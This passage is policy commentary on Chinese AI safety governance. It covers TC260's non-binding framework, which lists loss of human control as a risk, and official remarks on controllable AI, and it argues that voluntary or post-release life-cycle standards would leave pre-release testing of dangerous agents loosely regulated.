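Chinese officials do talk about the danger. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version, has listed loss of human control as a risk since the first version in 2024, but it is guidance and imposes no penalties. At the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi Jinping called for greater awareness of risk and for safe and controllable AI, in remarks quoted in People's Daily's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026). China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) covers a report describing a broader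 move away from focusing only on technological development.

The promised life-cycle standards could close the gap, since a model's life cycle begins well before its release. If the standards are voluntary, or apply only once a service is public, a Chinese laboratory will still be able to test a dangerous agent under rules written for chatbots.
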